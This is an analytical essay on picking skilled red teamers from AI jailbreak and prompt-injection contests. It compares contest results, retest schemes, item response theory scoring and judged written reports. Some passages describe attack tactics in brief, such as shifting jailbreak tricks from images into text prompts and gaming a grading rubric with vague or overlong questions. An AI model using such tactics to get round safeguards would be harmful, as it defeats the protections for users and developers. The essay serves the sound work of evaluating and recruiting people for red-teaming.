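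Participants had to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000. Only about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Nobody got answers to all ten. The best result was six by the stricter of two standards, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

Sharma and colleagues don't report whether people with higher grades did better. Anthropic could check, because it has each person's grades, results and activity logs. The simplest test would be whether the grade for effort predicted who became active. But the comparison would cover only admitted people, whose grades were similarly high. To learn what it loses by rejecting applicants with lower grades, Anthropic would have to admit some of them at random.

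The grades may not predict much. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were unrelated to their accuracy, and applicants can now ask an AI model to write their answers. Applications are more useful for assessing what a contest doesn't measure, such as whether someone has the time and would handle dangerous findings responsibly.

### Qualifying on one set of targets, competing on another

In the red-teaming track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams had to build an automated method for eliciting bad behaviour from a language model, so the results ranked programs, not skill at writing attacks by hand. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), teams could make five submissions a day during 14 weeks of practice, with a leaderboard that didn't count towards the final ranking. They then had five days and only five submissions to attack a different model. Manual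 evaluation decided the final order of the top ten teams (Mazeika, *TDC 2023 Update*, 2023).

A long practice phase gives newcomers time to learn the task, and a limit on final submissions stops anyone from repeating an attack until it happens to work. But a single mistake matters more when there are only five submissions.

NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence used an open contest as a qualifier in 2024. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled to attack three models online, for example by making a meal planner give harmful advice. The organisers drew the red teamers for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. These red teamers attacked office software from four companies and also judged how useful a set of risk categories was. The second event therefore tested new skills on new targets, but the paper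 doesn't compare people's scores in the two events.

Two team contests published scores from both stages. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS 2025, where 86 teams used images and text to jailbreak two models whose inner workings they could examine. The top 20 then faced new harmful requests and a third, hidden model. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest at the computer-vision conference CVPR, where 54 teams attacked a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Of these, 21 advanced to new scenes and an additional hidden model.

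| Contest | First-phase ranks of the second phase's top five | Second-phase ranks of the first phase's top five |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS 2025 | 15, 6, 9, 7, 8 | 9, 6, 8, 11, 10 |
| CVPR 2026 (before disqualifications) | 5, 18, 2, 4, 3 | 6, 3, 5, 4, 1 |

A recruiter who hired the top five after the first phase of ATLAS would have missed all of the final top five. In the CVPR contest, the same approach would have found four of the final top five, missing only the team that came second.

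Among teams that appear on both leaderboards, the correlation between first- and second-phase scores was about 0.6 in each contest. It would probably have been higher if the weaker teams had also continued. But among the top ten teams from the first phase of ATLAS, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.16, so their exact order did not predict how they did in the second phase.

These are among the closest published tests of whether early success carries over to new targets, but the entrants were teams, many of which used optimisation software. The second phases also kept the models from the first, which contributed two thirds of the final score in ATLAS and half in the CVPR contest. A test on entirely new models might have shown a weaker correlation.

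At least some of the reshuffling reflected learning rather than luck. The team that rose from 15th to first in ATLAS said it had put too many of its verbal tricks into the images, where the models understood text less well. It moved some of them into the written prompts for the second phase. A retest therefore lets people show that they can learn from failure, which a first score can't measure.

### Better ways to count breaks

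An organiser can also improve the first round, for example by rerunning each break three times and counting it only if it works in at least two of those reruns. An attack that works 90% of the time passes this test 97% of the time, and an attack that works 10% of the time passes 3% of the time. For the 2025 agent challenge, this would have taken only about 186,000 extra runs, roughly a tenth of the number of attempts contestants made.

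Reruns reduce random error, but they can't fix a bad definition of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) separates errors in estimating attack success rates from flaws in how researchers define what they want to measure. Anthropic's test had the second problem. Its grading program compared each answer with a list of key points, and contestants learned to score well with vague questions or very long answers. The model's answers contained many of the right terms but were much less useful to an attacker than they looked. Rerunning these attacks would have confirmed them as successes, so someone also has to read a sample of each leader's breaks.

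To separate skill from effort, an organiser needs to know how long each person spent. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from logs. They divided time into fixed intervals and counted each one in which a person sent at least one query, choosing the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though participants may have overstated their hours in the survey. Estimates for individuals would be less precise, but the method takes little work and can be used on past contests that kept timestamps. The organiser could then compare everyone's score after their first 20 hours. Ranking people by breaks per hour would be worse, because it favours anyone who stops after the easy targets.

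Limiting attempts is a more direct solution. Extra attempts can hide the difference between contestants with success rates of 10% and 2% per attempt, but if both have only 20 attempts, their chances of at least one break are 88% and 33%. Organisers could also penalise inaccurate submissions. *SoK* (2026) studies a US defence agency's contest for automated bug-finding systems, in which the organisers multiplied each team's total by a factor based on the accuracy of its submissions. Both rules discourage the long experiments that sometimes uncover the unusual weaknesses sponsors pay for. A contest could therefore allow unlimited attempts when awarding prizes and use a short round with limited attempts for recruitment.

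Counting distinct methods instead of breaks would stop one template from dominating a person's score, but distinct methods are hard to define. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) analysed 208,095 different prompts from Microsoft's prompt-injection contest. One clustering algorithm found 198 groups and left 92,615 prompts ungrouped. A language model sorted the successful attacks from the contest's second phase into 12 families. The same contestant could therefore be credited with one method or ten, depending on the definition.

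Contestants also adapt to whatever the organiser counts. The Trojan Detection Challenge measured the diversity of attacks and prohibited artificial ways to raise it, such as adding random text to a prompt. In the CodaLab forum thread *Boosting the diversity metric*, a contestant asked whether running the same algorithm from 50 random starting points would be acceptable. For recruitment, having experts read a sample of the leaders' attacks may be more practical. Twenty attacks from each of 50 people would total 1,000.

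In the second phase of its contest, Microsoft used a filter to block the first phase's attacks and paraphrases of them. This required returning participants to find new methods, without Microsoft having to count them. Successful attacks became rarer, though Microsoft had also strengthened the other defences. The published records include a team identifier and a timestamp for each attempt. If the identifiers stayed the same in both phases, researchers could already use these records to check whether the teams that did well in the first phase were also the best at replacing their blocked attacks.

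### Rating attackers and targets together

A break on a hard target should be worth more than one on an easy target, but organisers don't know in advance which targets are hard. Item response theory estimates people's skill and the targets' difficulty together, from the pattern of successes and failures. Its basic formula is

P(break) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the contestant's skill, b is the target's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the target separates stronger contestants from weaker ones. A contestant whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The simplest version, called the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every target. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which language models set problems for one another, notes that the Rasch model is mathematically identical to a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches.

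Suppose one contestant breaks 8 of 10 targets of difficulty −1, and another breaks 4 of 10 targets of difficulty 1. In the Rasch model, the best estimate of a contestant's skill is the targets' difficulty plus the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. That is −1 + ln(8/2) = 0.39 for the first contestant and 1 + ln(4/6) = 0.59 for the second. The second contestant therefore gets a higher rating with half as many breaks.

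RedTeam Arena, a public site where people try to make models say forbidden words, used this approach for its leaderboard. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* explains that the site treats each round as a match between a player and a combination of model and prompt. The difficulty of the combination is the model's strength plus the prompt's, and the site updates all three ratings after each match. This leaves fewer numbers to estimate. For the 22 models and 44 behaviours of the 2025 agent challenge, a separate difficulty for every combination would mean 968 numbers, while this method needs only 66, one for each model and one for each behaviour. The method assumes that a behaviour adds the same difficulty on every model, which won't be true if a developer has trained its model against that behaviour in particular.

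The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between skill and difficulty. *Inverse Suitability* (2026), a paper on rating riders and the conditions they face, points out that adding the same amount to every skill and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore usually set the average skill to zero, so a rating of 0.59 means 0.59 above the average of that contest's field. As with Elo ratings, ratings from different contests can be compared only if the contests share some people or targets.

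If everyone makes a fair attempt at every target, the Rasch model ranks people in exactly the same order as a simple count of breaks. The model helps when people attack different targets. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) used simulated data to compare a weak security system tested only on simple attacks with a strong one tested on more advanced attacks. Simple averages are misleading in such cases, while item response theory can recover the true order. To use it, a red-teaming organiser would have to record failed attempts, so that targets someone tried and failed to break can be distinguished from targets they never tried.

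Item response theory can't separate people who have broken every target. Without further assumptions, the model's best estimate of their skill is infinite, so the five people who tied for first in the agent challenge would still be tied. Organisers can solve this by using harder targets. In the Rasch model, the information a target gives about a person is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the person's chance of breaking it. A target they would break 95% of the time therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one they would break half the time.

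Studies of forecasters give mixed evidence on whether item response theory identifies skill better than simpler scores. Himmelstein and colleagues found that it predicted later accuracy better than simple averages did. But Atanasov and Himmelstein list slightly lower correlations between separate sets of questions from the same tournament for item response theory than for ordinary scores (0.30 versus 0.36 for volunteers, and 0.53 versus 0.54 for paid workers). Organisers would probably gain more from collecting more evidence about each person than from using more elaborate scoring.

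Organisers also need to use Kelley's formula to pull scores from short records towards the average. This adds no expense, but contestants may object when someone with a lower raw score ranks above them.

### Hiring the top 10 or retesting the top 50

An organiser who wants to hire 10 people from a contest with 1,000 entrants could hire the top 10 straight away. Alternatively, they could invite the top 50 to a second round on new targets and hire the 10 with the highest total scores across both rounds.

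The example assumes that skill and luck are normally distributed, that each round has a reliability of 0.4 across the whole field, and that luck in one round is unrelated to luck in the other. It also assumes that both rounds require the same skill and that everyone invited takes part. The table gives the average skill of the 10 people hired, in standard deviations above the average entrant, and how many of them are among the 50 most skilled people in the field.

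| Method | Average skill of those hired | Number in the true top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the top 10 from the first round | 1.7 | 5 |
| Retest the top 20 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Retest the top 50 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Retest all 1,000 | 2.0 | 7 |

Retesting 50 people brings nearly all the benefit of retesting everyone, because few people outside the top 50 would have a high enough total to be hired. If the organiser used the first score only to decide whom to invite, then ranked the 50 on the second round alone, the average would still be 1.9. An organiser who suspects that many first-round scores came from reused templates can therefore leave them out of the final ranking without lowering the average much.

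A second round becomes more valuable the more the work differs from the contest, so assuming that both rounds require the same skill favours hiring immediately. Suppose instead that skill on the old targets has a correlation of 0.7 with skill on the new ones, which matter to the employer. The top 10 from the first round would average only 1.2 on the new targets. Retesting 50 people and giving the first score less weight would raise this to about 1.7.

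A better second round would also help. If reruns, equal hours and more varied targets raised that round's reliability to 0.6, the original average of 2.0 would rise to about 2.1.

A second round helps less if people don't turn up. In Anthropic's test, fewer than half of those invited became active. If half of the 50 decline at random, the people hired average about 1.8. Refusals would also lower the average from hiring immediately, to 1.5, because the organiser would have to go down to about 20th place to find 10 people who accept. Paying people for the second round would probably improve attendance, and it would be fairer to the 40 who give up their time and aren't hired.

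### Missing good people and hiring lucky ones

Someone who hires from a leaderboard can make two mistakes: hiring people who were merely lucky and missing people who are skilled. In the example, hiring the top 10 after one round brings in five people from outside the true top 50 and misses eight of the ten most skilled. Moving the cutoff reduces one mistake and increases the other, since hiring more people catches more of the best but also more who were lucky. A second round reduces both mistakes because it adds information, but retesting the top 50 still misses about seven of the ten best.

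About five of those seven don't reach the second round, because the 50 top scorers invited to it include only about half of the ten most skilled people. The top 100 would include about seven of them. An organiser who especially wants to avoid missing exceptional people should therefore invite a larger group, even if the average skill of those hired hardly changes.

Whether it is worse to hire a weak tester or overlook a skilled one depends on the work. If ten people test the same system, one weak tester does little harm because the others may find what that person missed, but a developer who relies on one tester has no such backup. An organiser can limit the harm from hiring someone who was only lucky by starting with a short contract. An organiser who overlooks a skilled tester has no similar remedy, unless that person enters another contest.

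Organisers can also see when someone they chose performs poorly, but not when someone they rejected would have performed well, so they may become too strict without noticing. They could measure the problem by giving five of the 50 places to people chosen at random from further down the leaderboard. If those five did nearly as well as the rest, the first round would be a poor filter.

### Written reports and skills that leaderboards omit

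A red teamer who finds a failure has to convince the developer that it is real and explain how much it matters. The 2024 DEF CON contest on the OLMo model tested this ability. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, report that 495 participants submitted 200 written reports over two days. Judges considered whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the model's documentation.

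Most reports failed the first check, often because they gave one example of a known weakness instead of showing that the model failed systematically. Contestants had to collect hundreds of samples to win the higher prizes, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The system logged every prompt and response, so contestants couldn't hide failed attacks. Spot checks found that claims in several reports didn't match the logs. Employers have good reason to avoid people who exaggerate, and a count of breaks wouldn't have identified them.

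One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single jailbreaks, which the judges rejected. The judges then introduced bounties of $50 for interesting examples and $500 for systematic flaws. By the end of the first day, they had stopped paying the smaller bounty for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them. After several discussions with the judges, the engineer produced systematic evidence and eventually earned $2,350, including a prize for the greatest body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His first few reports would have been a poor guide to what he could do with feedback, though the judges' coaching makes it harder to know how he would have done alone.

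Judging reports takes a lot of work. CSET (2024) describes a team of judges who worked nonstop all weekend to assess them by hand. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system like the one on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, which gives people access to different programmes based on their record. That would save judges time but make it harder for newcomers to get noticed. A recruiter could instead ask for reports only in the second round. If 50 finalists each wrote one report, and two judges each spent half an hour on every report, the judging would take 50 hours of judges' time.

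Requiring a report can also eliminate strong attackers. The teams that came third and seventh in the CVPR contest's second phase didn't submit their technical reports by the deadline, so the organisers removed them from the final ranking. A missing report is useful information if the job involves regular reporting. But a team might also skip the report because it has no interest in presenting at a workshop, so a recruiter should ask for the reason before rejecting the team.

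The ability to judge severity needs a separate test, because people usually write up the failure that makes them look best. An organiser could ask every finalist to rank the same 20 breaks by how much harm they could cause, then compare the answers with rankings from several experts. The set could include an answer like those in Anthropic's test that scored well on the rubric but would have been little use to an attacker. The organiser should leave any breaks the experts disagree about out of the score. Everyone would work on the same material for the same length of time, so the results wouldn't depend on who had found a good template or had the most free time.
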